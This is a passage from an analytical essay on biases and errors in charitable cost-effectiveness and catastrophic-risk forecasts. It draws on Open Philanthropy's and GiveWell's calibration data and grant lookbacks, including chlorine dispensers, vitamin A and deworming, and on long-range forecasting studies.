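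A donor who overestimates a small chance of success in this way will overestimate the expected benefit by the same factor. But the rarest causes of death in the study, such as botulism, still killed about one American in 100 million each year, and official records gave the true figures. The study therefore doesn't show how far people would misjudge a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction.

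The way a question is asked can greatly change people's probability estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, surveyed members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median estimate was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave the probabilities of some rare events for comparison, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

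The researchers changed two things at once, so the comparison can't show whether the odds or the examples had more effect. Either explanation is plausible. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those look like small numbers. But a list of extremely rare events may also suggest that the answer should be extremely small, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better.

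If a donor takes her probability from such a survey, its wording could affect where she gives. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that $1 billion of work would remove a tenth of the risk and that she counts only people now alive. Her $5,000 would save about one life if spent on bednets. If spent on reducing the risk, it would save 200 lives in expectation if the risk is 5%, but only about 0.0003 if the risk is 1 in 15 million.

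Specialists have thought about the subject for longer and may be harder to sway. But the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. This list could influence people who are unsure of their own estimate, making their answers agree more closely than their independent opinions would.

### Stories, lists and chains

People sometimes judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of them alone, although it can't be. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a politically active philosophy graduate called Linda to 142 students, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

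Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. The invasion gave the analysts a reason to expect a suspension, so the combination seemed more likely.

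A charity's account of how its work will lead to results could have the same effect on a grant-maker, since each added detail makes the story easier to believe but gives it another way to be wrong. People make this error less often when asked about numbers of people instead of percentages. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, about a health survey, 65% of participants made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description.

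Dividing an event into alternatives usually makes it seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked 120 Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen American death. Those who judged natural causes as a whole gave a probability of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. An analyst who adds up separate estimates of several routes to catastrophe may therefore get a higher total than one who judges the catastrophe as a whole.

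People also give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". After the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that category should have risen to about 47%, but participants put it at 14%. An analyst who lists three ways a programme could fail may likewise put too little probability on all the others.

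When an analyst divides an event into steps that must all succeed, she multiplies their probabilities, and small errors can compound. For example, to remove lead from paint, a charity must hire a capable team, win the government's attention and get a law passed, and then officials must enforce the law and manufacturers must comply. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the campaign has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of success.

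| The analyst's mistake | Her estimate | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| She puts each step at 90% | 59% | 33% |
| She puts each step at 70% | 17% | 33% |
| She omits a sixth step with a 50% chance of success | 33% | 16% |
| She omits a fallback plan that works a quarter of the time when the campaign fails | 33% | 50% |

An error of ten percentage points would look minor in any one step, but errors of that size in the same direction at every step nearly double or halve the final answer. If the errors were independent and each was equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, the final estimate would be right on average. But about one campaign in 32 would be overestimated at every step and come out at 59%, and a grant-maker who ranked many similar campaigns would probably fund that one first.

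Treating the steps as independent can make the answer far too low. Suppose half of all governments are sympathetic and the rest are hostile. Each step has a 90% chance of success under a sympathetic government and a 10% chance under a hostile one. The average chance for each step is 50%, and multiplying five such chances gives 3%. The actual chance that all five steps succeed is 30%, because an early success is good evidence that the government is sympathetic. After the first step succeeds, the chance for the second rises to 82%, and for each later step it is about 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into many steps and failing to raise the probability of later steps given that the earlier ones succeeded.

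Writing out the steps can correct for the appeal of a good story, but it can also overcorrect, so neither a long chain of steps nor a single overall guess is necessarily the more cautious method.

### Predicting what a programme will do

People can predict a total fairly accurately and still badly misjudge the difference a programme makes, which is what charity models depend on. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, 1,200 local officials predicted how far people would walk for a charitable reward. Their average prediction was 6,876 steps a day, only 16% above the actual 5,905. But the control group had walked 5,743 steps a day before the experiment began. Measured from that baseline, the officials expected the reward to add about 1,130 steps, roughly seven times the actual increase of about 160. The researchers' own estimate of the effect was 170 steps, too small to distinguish from zero.

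The officials also overestimated how many people would choose the charity reward. When people in the experiment could earn money either for themselves or for charity, 18.8% chose charity, while the officials had predicted 55.2%. An official who multiplied the predicted take-up by the predicted effect would have overestimated the benefit per person offered the scheme by a factor of about twenty.

The typical official was more accurate than the average forecast suggests. The median forecast was 6,300 steps, which was still too high but was below the 6,740 that people walked when they earned the money themselves. The median forecasts were therefore in the correct order for the two rewards, although 40.2% of the officials got the order wrong. The officials knew the result for the financial reward when they made their forecasts, which may have drawn some of them towards it. They slightly underestimated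 how healthy people would say they felt, so they weren't optimistic about everything.

Other professionals have made similar mistakes. Samek and Longfield (2023), cited in *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, found that fundraisers greatly overestimated the value of calling donors to thank them. In a large field experiment, the calls had no effect on later giving.

Academic experts did better in a study by DellaVigna and Pope (2018). Nearly 10,000 people earned money by repeatedly pressing two keys on a keyboard, and 208 academics predicted how hard they would work under 15 different incentives. The average of the academics' forecasts was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. More senior and more widely cited academics were no more accurate than the others. Averaging worked well because many of the errors were in opposite directions. It helped much less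 with the charitable walking scheme, where most forecasts were too high.

### Whether calculation removes more bias than it adds

These errors are a reason to abandon expected-value models only if people choose better without them. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene) reviews evidence that donors also make serious mistakes without such models. In one study, people were willing to give about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, an error psychologists call scope neglect. Many donors also think that saving one life for certain is more effective than a 10% chance of saving 100, although the second option saves ten lives on average. And people often dismiss saving a small share of a vast number of victims as insignificant, even if that share amounts to many lives.

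Donors also seem to underestimate how much charities differ. Caviola and colleagues report that laypeople think the best charities working on global poverty are about 1.5 times as cost-effective as typical ones, while experts put the ratio at about 100. But errors in the experts' estimates would make the differences between charities look larger, so this comparison somewhat overstates the laypeople's error. If the true ratio were 10, the experts would be wrong by a factor of ten and the laypeople by about seven. The experts are closer if the true ratio is above about 12.

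Scope neglect is stronger evidence for calculation, because it doesn't depend on experts' estimates. Suppose two programmes cost the same and would help each person equally, but one would reach 100 times as many people. A donor who ignores scale has no reason to prefer the larger programme, but an analyst who multiplies would correctly choose it even if she overestimated the smaller programme's effect per person by a factor of twenty, as in the walking example.

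That defence fails for extinction if the probability comes from people whose answers can change by a factor of 750,000 depending on how the question is worded. An error that large could outweigh almost any difference in scale.

Numerical judgements contain useful information when people can check them. Researchers analysed 764,448 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting about world politics, and found that rounding the probabilities into broad categories made them less accurate. The loss of accuracy did not come only from extreme probabilities or short-range questions. Replacing "70%" with "likely" to avoid false precision would have lost some of what the forecasters knew.

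### Trained analysts working in teams

Most participants in laboratory experiments answer alone, without looking anything up, and never see the same kind of question again. *Developing expert political judgment* criticises earlier studies for relying on one-off tasks and on training that often lasted only 10 to 15 minutes. Some experiments may also exaggerate overconfidence by using unusually tricky questions. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence tends to fall when researchers choose questions at random from a familiar subject, but Soll and colleagues chose theirs at random and still found overconfidence of ten percentage points.

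People who make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results can be very well calibrated. In 1967 and 1968, American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain in the next forecast period differed from actual frequencies by an average of only three percentage points. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) studied thousands of people who predicted world events over three years. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about three percentage points, and by only one among those who had both training and a team.

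Charity analysts have some of the same advantages. They can spend weeks on a question, read the relevant trials and have colleagues criticise their assumptions. But they may wait years to learn whether a programme worked, and often never find out what would have happened without it. Their colleagues are also less likely to catch an error in a trial that they all rely on than a mistake in one analyst's arithmetic.

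## Grant-makers' forecasts and cost estimates checked against results

Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have checked some of their past predictions. Their staff attach probabilities to events, such as a grantee reaching a milestone, and later record whether those events happened. GiveWell has also begun to compare the good it expected a grant to do with the good that later evidence suggests it did.

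### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they can add predictions to the write-up. One prediction was that a grantee had a 70% chance of having staff in at least two European countries besides the United Kingdom by January 2018. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 of them true or false. The table groups Prieto's counts into broader bands.

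| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| Above 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| Above 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| Above 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The staff were well calibrated except when they felt almost certain. They made only eight such forecasts, but if each had really been 95% likely to come true, independently of the others, the chance of three or more failing would have been less than 1%.

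The forecasts show little sign of general optimism. They averaged roughly 50% to 55%, depending on where they fell within their bands, and 51% of the events happened. Forecasts of 10% or less averaged 6%, but five of the 44 events (11%) happened. Optimism would have made these forecasts too high rather than too low. The samples are small, but they suggest slight overprecision at both ends of the scale.

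The overall Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for someone who always said 50%. In slides for a workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the score has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of forecasts at that probability that came true. A value of 0.004 means a typical gap of about six percentage points. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of forecasts that came true in each probability band and the share that came true overall, so it rises as forecasters get better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Base uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened and is highest when half of them did.

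Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. The staff had much more room to improve their resolution, which was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Someone could match that by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did. Prieto relays a likely explanation from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but resolution takes research. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes.

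So the staff judged their own uncertainty fairly well, but they knew little about which projects would succeed. Untrained forecasters in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored about the same, at 0.21, and the combined forecasts on the public platform Metaculus averaged 0.150. Those forecasters answered different questions and could revise their answers, so the comparison is rough.

The person who made a forecast usually also judged whether it had come true, often after talking to the grantee. Of the 94 forecasts given a 70% to 80% chance, 65 (69%) were judged to have come true. If staff had been too generous in counting nine of those as true, the correct share would be 60%. Prieto warns that staff may also have unintentionally chosen easy questions. Another 602 forecasts had come due without a verdict, either because nobody had scored them yet or because staff could not or did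 not assess them. Many of these concerned grants that were still active, so they may differ from the rest.

Accuracy did not fall for events further in the future, but about half the forecasts looked no more than two years ahead and only 13% looked four years or more. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. He adds in his slides that the forecasts did not seem to be getting more accurate over time.

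Good calibration about milestones is also weak evidence of good calibration about impact. Some forecasts were about hiring, and one gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy itself would want to renew the grant. A grant-maker could be perfectly calibrated about how many researchers a group will hire and still overestimate by a factor of a thousand how much those researchers will reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

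### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 staff forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Events that staff gave a better than even chance happened slightly less often than they expected, and events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. In the 10–20% band, for example, the average forecast was 17% and a quarter of the events happened. Again, this looks more like slight overprecision than general optimism.

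However, GiveWell found that its staff and grantees often expected work to finish sooner than it did. In January 2022, for example, staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate for a water programme would be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By April 2023, they had too little new data to update the estimate. They extended the deadline to October 2024, and the forecast then also proved too optimistic about the programme's cost-effectiveness.

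GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year and to train its researchers in forecasting. It now also scores the forecasts for individual grants when it reviews those grants, and one review shows a problem that a calibration chart would not.

### The deworming estimate that was wrong by a factor of 100

Cost-effectiveness estimates can be wrong by far more than a few percentage points. MacAskill recommended Deworm the World using an estimated cost of $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year, which came from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. In 2011 GiveWell examined the spreadsheet behind that estimate and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to about $326, nearly a hundred times as much.

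MacAskill's allowance for waste had raised the cost only to $4.60. With the corrected figure, the same allowance gives about $440.

Global health specialists made the mistake in the deworming estimate, and an organisation close to effective altruism found it. But donors had noticed deworming because its estimated cost-effectiveness was so high, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

GiveWell went on to support deworming for a different reason: in a Kenyan study, treated children earned more as adults. GiveWell's model counts only 13% of that effect. The long-run evidence comes mainly from one study, and the health gains explain little of the rise in income, so much of the result is probably due to chance. If the study implied a 10% rise in income, the model would use 1.3%, before a further deduction for places with fewer worms. In the shrinkage formula, with a prior centred on zero,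 a weight of 13% means the variance of the study's error is nearly seven times the variance of the prior.

GiveWell's 87% discount counts against the criticism that it takes estimates literally. But the discount is itself a judgement that nobody can check soon, because a new trial would need about two decades to measure adult incomes. Counting 26% of the effect instead of 13% would double the estimated income benefit. In 2022 GiveWell removed four deworming organisations from its list of top charities, which it told staff was a move to clearer and more consistent criteria.

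### Two early reviews with opposite results

GiveWell published its first lookbacks in July 2025, after 18 years of recommending charities. A lookback compares what GiveWell expected from a grant with what it judges to have happened, usually two or three years later. A staff member told a reader that before the lookbacks, GiveWell had reviewed organisations and major failures but had never formally evaluated its past grants.

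One of the two grants gave $17 million to New Incentives, which pays small sums to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their children for vaccinations. GiveWell's *What We’ve Learned from Our First Lookbacks* raises the estimate of deaths averted from 4,300 to 7,900. The cost per enrolled child turned out to be about $20 instead of $40. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to the program's growth, greater efficiency and a fall in the value of Nigeria's currency, but had not worked out how much each contributed.

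The other grant paid Helen Keller Intl to expand vitamin A supplementation to five more Nigerian states. GiveWell had expected the money spent in the first two years to avert 2,200 deaths and now thinks it averted about 450. New data suggested that fewer children lacked vitamin A than GiveWell had assumed, and that more would have received supplements anyway. GiveWell originally rated the programme at 24 times the value of giving people cash and now rates it at 2 to 11 times, depending on the state.

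Acting on revised estimates can also do damage. Helen Keller left two of the states soon after starting, because GiveWell's 2022 figures for them were too low. GiveWell thinks leaving so soon may have strained relations with the state governments and contributed to a later fall in coverage. It now describes state-level data as especially noisy.

In the first version of the New Incentives review, GiveWell estimated that $120 million of funding, some of it not yet spent, had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later it found a mistake in the calculation and raised the estimate to 45,000. The first estimate was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the original forecast had been too low by a similar factor, 1.8.

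### Chlorine dispensers that few people used

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action's chlorine dispenser programme in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. The charity installs tanks of chlorine beside rural water points, and people turn a valve to add a dose to their container before they fill it. GiveWell's *Lookback* on the grant, from September 2025, reports that installation had gone well. Evidence Action was running about 53,000 dispensers, slightly more than planned, and had spent 8% less than expected.

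The estimated number of users appeared to be too high. A separate study in Kenya, partly funded by GiveWell, had found chlorine in far fewer homes than Evidence Action's own surveys had. A follow-up suggested that about 40% fewer Kenyans used the dispensers than Evidence Action had believed. GiveWell had no such evidence for Uganda or Malawi, so it assumed a shortfall of 25% there. Because it had already deducted 10% in 2022 for possible exaggeration, its overall estimate of users fell by only about 20%. It lowered the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from seven times that of cash transfers to five times.

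Independent researchers then surveyed Uganda and Malawi. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* says that about 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than its monitoring had indicated. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25* gives about 2 million users instead of 5 million. GiveWell decided not to renew the grant. Evidence Action is closing its dispensers in Malawi over two years and keeping just over half of its Ugandan operation, which it estimates costs $618 per disability-adjusted life year. Its limit is $690, so an estimate 12% higher would have ruled out Uganda too.

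Evidence Action gives several reasons why its surveys went wrong. The volunteers who looked after the dispensers and encouraged people to use them also listed the households to visit, so the samples left out many non-users. The charity's own staff, who naturally wanted the programme to succeed, collected the data. They measured chlorine by matching the colour of a water sample to a wheel, which leaves room for judgement. Supervisors telephoned 5–10% of the households afterwards, but they checked only that staff had followed the procedure, not that the results were accurate. Julie Faller, a programme director, says in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) that three or four biases multiplied together to produce the gap. For example, four errors that each inflated the count by a third would more than triple it.

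GiveWell saw the risk of exaggeration each time but allowed too little for it. Its September 2025 review also shows how a careful sensitivity analysis can miss the main problem. Varying the effect of chlorine on child deaths gave a result of four to six times the value of cash, and varying the background death rate gave five to six. GiveWell used only a rough adjustment for the number of users and called that adjustment very provisional. If the rest of the original model was right, a third as many users would reduce the result from seven times the value of cash to between two and three.

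The same review scored 13 forecasts about the grant. Seven (54%) came true, compared with an average confidence of 65%. Seven of the 13 were about monitoring data, and six of those were correct, so GiveWell concluded that it had been slightly underconfident about the precision of that data. One of those six predicted that the share of people using dispensers in new areas would be within 10% of the share in existing areas. Both figures came from Evidence Action's surveys, and we now know that such surveys greatly overcounted users, so this result shows only that the staff correctly predicted what the surveys would find.

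### Nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

For a 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveWell looked for an effect on deaths. Net campaigns had reached Congolese provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before it. GiveWell found that the campaigns had reduced children's risk of death by about a quarter, close to what its model had assumed. The grant appeared to be about as cost-effective as expected or slightly better.

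This is better evidence than a count of nets delivered, though it falls short of a randomised trial. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* explains that the comparison allowed for each province's existing trend in child deaths. The comparison left out towns and the less malarial half of the country, so the average effect elsewhere may be smaller. If other health programmes arrived at the same time as the nets, the estimated effect of the nets could include those programmes' benefits.

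GiveWell also commissioned its own survey and sent interviewers to five provinces, especially to places where campaigns had run into trouble. The interviewers heard about fraud, favouritism and people building rafts out of nets. Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, said the model already allowed for roughly this level of trouble.

GiveWell drew on the mortality analysis for its largest grant so far, $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2027 to 2029. It expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100 (*Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029*, 2026). Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which has raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion.

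Critics of the nets estimates have focused on other inputs. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading—Part 3* estimates that nets avert 0.98 deaths per thousand child-years of coverage, compared with GiveWell's 2.72. Both figures assume that nets cut child mortality by 17%, but the critic uses a lower death rate without nets, 7.7 per thousand instead of 11.9, and drops an 80% upward adjustment for malaria's share of deaths. The Congolese comparison supports GiveWell on the proportional effect of nets where malaria is common, but it can't show what the death rate without nets would be in other countries.

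### Advice to a government in Tanzania

Success is harder to judge when a charity helps a government do something the government already wanted to do. Between 2016 and 2022 GiveWell recommended about $13 million for Results for Development, which first bought amoxicillin tablets for children with pneumonia in Tanzania and later advised the government on supplying the tablets. The share of health facilities with the tablets in stock rose from 48% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. GiveWell says in its *Lookback* (2025) that it would make the grants again, but that the supply would probably have improved somewhat without them.

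To estimate how much the programme affected the availability of amoxicillin, GiveWell looked at medicines that the programme had not targeted. The estimate depends heavily on which of these medicines it uses. For several of them, the surveys began in May 2020, by which time 80% of facilities already had amoxicillin.

| Medicine | May 2020 | March 2022 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
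| Amoxicillin tablets | 80% | 90% | +10 |
| Zinc with rehydration salts | 69% | 59% | −10 |
| Benzylpenicillin injection | 84% | 90% | +6 |
| Iron and folic acid | 76% | 90% | +14 |
| Paracetamol | 62% | 99% | +37 |

Amoxicillin gained 20 percentage points relative to zinc and rehydration salts, but lost 27 relative to paracetamol. Results for Development suggested the comparison with the zinc packs because they had lost outside funding at the same time as amoxicillin. But GiveWell acknowledges that it did not choose a comparison in advance, and that this one makes the grant look better than the others do. The larger rise, between 2017 and 2020, came before most of these comparisons were available.

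GiveWell first estimated that the programme was worth five times the value of cash, and now estimates nine times. The middle half of its range runs from two to thirteen times, so GiveWell can't say with much confidence whether the grants beat the original estimate. It did not recheck how many children die of pneumonia or how well the drug works.

Reviews of four similar programmes had the same difficulty. For iron supplements in Indian schools, surveys commissioned by Evidence Action showed coverage rising by 34 percentage points, while government data showed a rise of 17 points. GiveWell (2026) spent only one to two weeks on each programme and updated little besides its estimates of costs and of what would have happened without the grant. It concluded that it should spend less time building detailed models of this kind of work and more time assessing whether a charity has a good relationship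 with the government.

### The critique of the top charities

GiveWell has also searched for mistakes without waiting for a grant to end. From August to November 2023, about five researchers spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, looking for ways the case for it could be wrong. Most had little experience of the programme, and one to four outside experts also commented on each charity. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists four mistakes and ten other issues that needed more work.

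GiveWell's most consequential mistake was relying on one source for death rates. It had been using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, to help decide which Nigerian states New Incentives should work in. A United Nations group publishes its own estimates, and among those states, the ones with higher child mortality in one set tended to have lower child mortality in the other. In Chad, the United Nations figure for malaria deaths among young children was about 2.5 times the institute's.

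GiveWell had also assumed that only about 5% of people would get a mosquito net from another source without a campaign, as in trials from around thirty years earlier. It now thinks 23% to 29% of young children in four countries would use one anyway, which lowers its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20–25%. This revision did not change any grant decisions.

The critics sometimes got the direction of an error wrong. They thought GiveWell might have overestimated New Incentives by about 10%, because vaccination rates had been rising without it. After further research, GiveWell decided it had adjusted too much for that rise, and increased its estimates by 8–20%. Someone outside the team later pointed out a possible bias in the published vitamin A trials that the critics had missed.

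The team predicted that fixing the problems would lead to $5–40 million of new grants in 2024 and prevent $5–40 million of others, out of about $325 million. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that the fixes led to $37 million of new grants and prevented $20 million, out of $340 million. Both results fell within the predicted ranges, though the ranges were wide and GiveWell estimated the results itself. Using several sources for death and disease rates accounted for $34 million of the new grants, mostly for malaria programmes in Chad, and $14 million of the prevented ones. In this case, the old estimates had led to good programmes missing out on funding more often than to weak ones receiving it.

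### Do the errors run in one direction?

GiveWell's known errors include both overestimates and underestimates. It overestimated vitamin A supplementation by a factor of about five and chlorine dispensers by about three. It underestimated New Incentives by nearly half, and it says a 2021 grant to Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron and vitamins to flour, was far more cost-effective than expected. In 2024 it also concluded that its benchmark, GiveDirectly's cash transfers, does three to four times as much good as it had thought. GiveWell had dropped GiveDirectly from its top charities in 2022, and the programme still falls below its threshold.

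The three large errors involving deaths add up to an overestimate. GiveWell expected New Incentives to avert 4,300 deaths, the vitamin A programme 2,200 and the full dispenser grant 9,000, or 15,500 in all. The later estimates are 7,900 for New Incentives, 450 for vitamin A and, if a third as many dispenser users means a third as many deaths averted, 3,000 for the dispensers. They total 11,350, about 27% less than expected. The optimizer's curse predicts an overestimate, but three grants are too few to establish an average, and the later estimate for New Incentives was above its forecast.

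GiveWell also did not choose grants for review at random. It picked the first two because enough time had passed, the money was substantial and the findings could inform upcoming decisions. It already had a warning from Kenya when it reviewed the dispensers. This selection could bias the results in either direction, because a programme that GiveWell is thinking of renewing may be doing better than average and one that has raised concerns may be doing worse.

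Lookbacks can show when GiveWell overestimated a programme it funded, but not when it underestimated one it rejected, because rejected grants leave no results to review. Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind the first lookbacks, recalls in the *Looking Back to Give Better* webinar that New Incentives was near the funding threshold when GiveWell first considered it. If staff had rejected it, they would probably never have learned that they had underestimated it.

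The measured results can depend on who does the measuring. GiveWell's staff did the lookbacks, and for New Incentives they relied largely on the charity's own enrolment and vaccination data. For the dispensers, the charity's monitoring showed no shortfall, GiveWell's adjusted estimate showed a shortfall of 20%, and the outside survey led to an estimate of about two-thirds. GiveWell has since included external surveys in all its recent water grants. Hassenfeld says that systematic checks of this kind are extremely rare among funders, so there is no good record to compare GiveWell's errors with.

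Even a well-run lookback usually replaces one modeled estimate with another. To estimate that New Incentives averted 7,900 deaths, GiveWell multiplied the number of children enrolled by effects that it extrapolated from an older trial and from research on vaccines. If vaccination in northern Nigeria saves half as many lives as GiveWell assumed, the forecast should have been 2,150 deaths averted and the later estimate 3,950, but the grant would still appear to have done nearly twice as well as expected. Of the four reviews that the webinar covered, only the one on Congolese nets tested the effect on mortality.

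Errors of this size matter most when GiveWell compares similar programmes. Cohen warns against treating a programme rated at eight times the value of cash as clearly worse than one at the threshold of ten. Suppose the errors are independent and a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of two. Going by the estimates alone, the programme rated at eight then has about a 41% chance of being the better one. Compared with a programme rated at 24, its chance is about 13%.

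## The record on long-range, catastrophic-risk and AI forecasts

GiveWell learned within four years that far fewer people used its chlorine dispensers than it had thought. But donors who try to prevent human extinction this century rely on forecasts that nobody can check for decades. Evidence about such forecasts has to come from older predictions whose dates have passed, and from the same forecasters' predictions about nearer events.

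### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reports that he searched for past forecasts looking at least ten years ahead but learned little about how accurate they tend to be. Many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones that most people receive. Others were precise, but suitable data to check them were missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the actual figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

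Short-range forecasts can be just as vague. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that within a year the West would have "at least 5 serious players" releasing "great open models". Two careful judges could disagree about whether that came true.

Past forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their record is little evidence of whether they were overconfident. It is usually impossible to tell whether the questions were hard, and a forecaster can build a good record on easy ones, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the current trend will continue, but Muehlhauser seldom found the data for this. Many forecasters had little reason to try hard, because nobody had planned to check their forecasts.

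The Good Judgment Project, the best-known research on forecasting skill, provides little evidence about long-range forecasts because most of its questions had horizons of only one to six months. In 2019 Open Philanthropy tried to build a better record for AI by commissioning 111 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously.

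Because long-range forecasts lack a track record, a donor who relies on a probability for an event in 2100 can't defend it by pointing to past successes. Her range should be wider for that reason, though the lack of a record doesn't prove that the forecasts are bad.

### Twenty-five-year forecasts of world politics

A better test became possible in 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had asked political specialists for forecasts in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored their forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would see their borders change. The table gives average Brier scores.

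| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Giving every case the true average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

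All the scores are low because most of the events did not happen. The last column is a demanding standard because nobody could have known in advance how often the events would happen. Nuclear specialists beat it comfortably in forecasts over ten and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% probability to countries that became nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Border specialists had no advantage over other forecasters.

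These results count against sceptics who had argued that forecasting politics this far ahead is impossible, but the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The specialists' success on nuclear weapons depends on their forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. To give forecasters a chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they suggest that most of the questions were easier than those in other tournaments, and that the forecasters may also have been unusually good.

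Over 25 years, the forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about six percentage points but underestimated border changes by about three. They also raised their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. When they gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years, their forecasts for ten and 25 years were mostly lower than this compounding implies.

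The study can't show whether anyone can judge very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything close to zero down to zero, which they did in 65% of cases. A forecaster who thought a risk was 1% and one who thought it was one in a billion would both have answered zero.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast of nuclear war was accurate. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and other forecasters put it at 18%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out within the first ten years, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through the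 25 years without a nuclear war.

### Experts and superforecasters on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on threats to humanity or superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. The organisers knew that the format was a poor fit because accuracy feedback is slow in this field and good early indicators of distant outcomes are hard to find, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). So the organisers also rewarded participants for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other people's forecasts.

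According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war.

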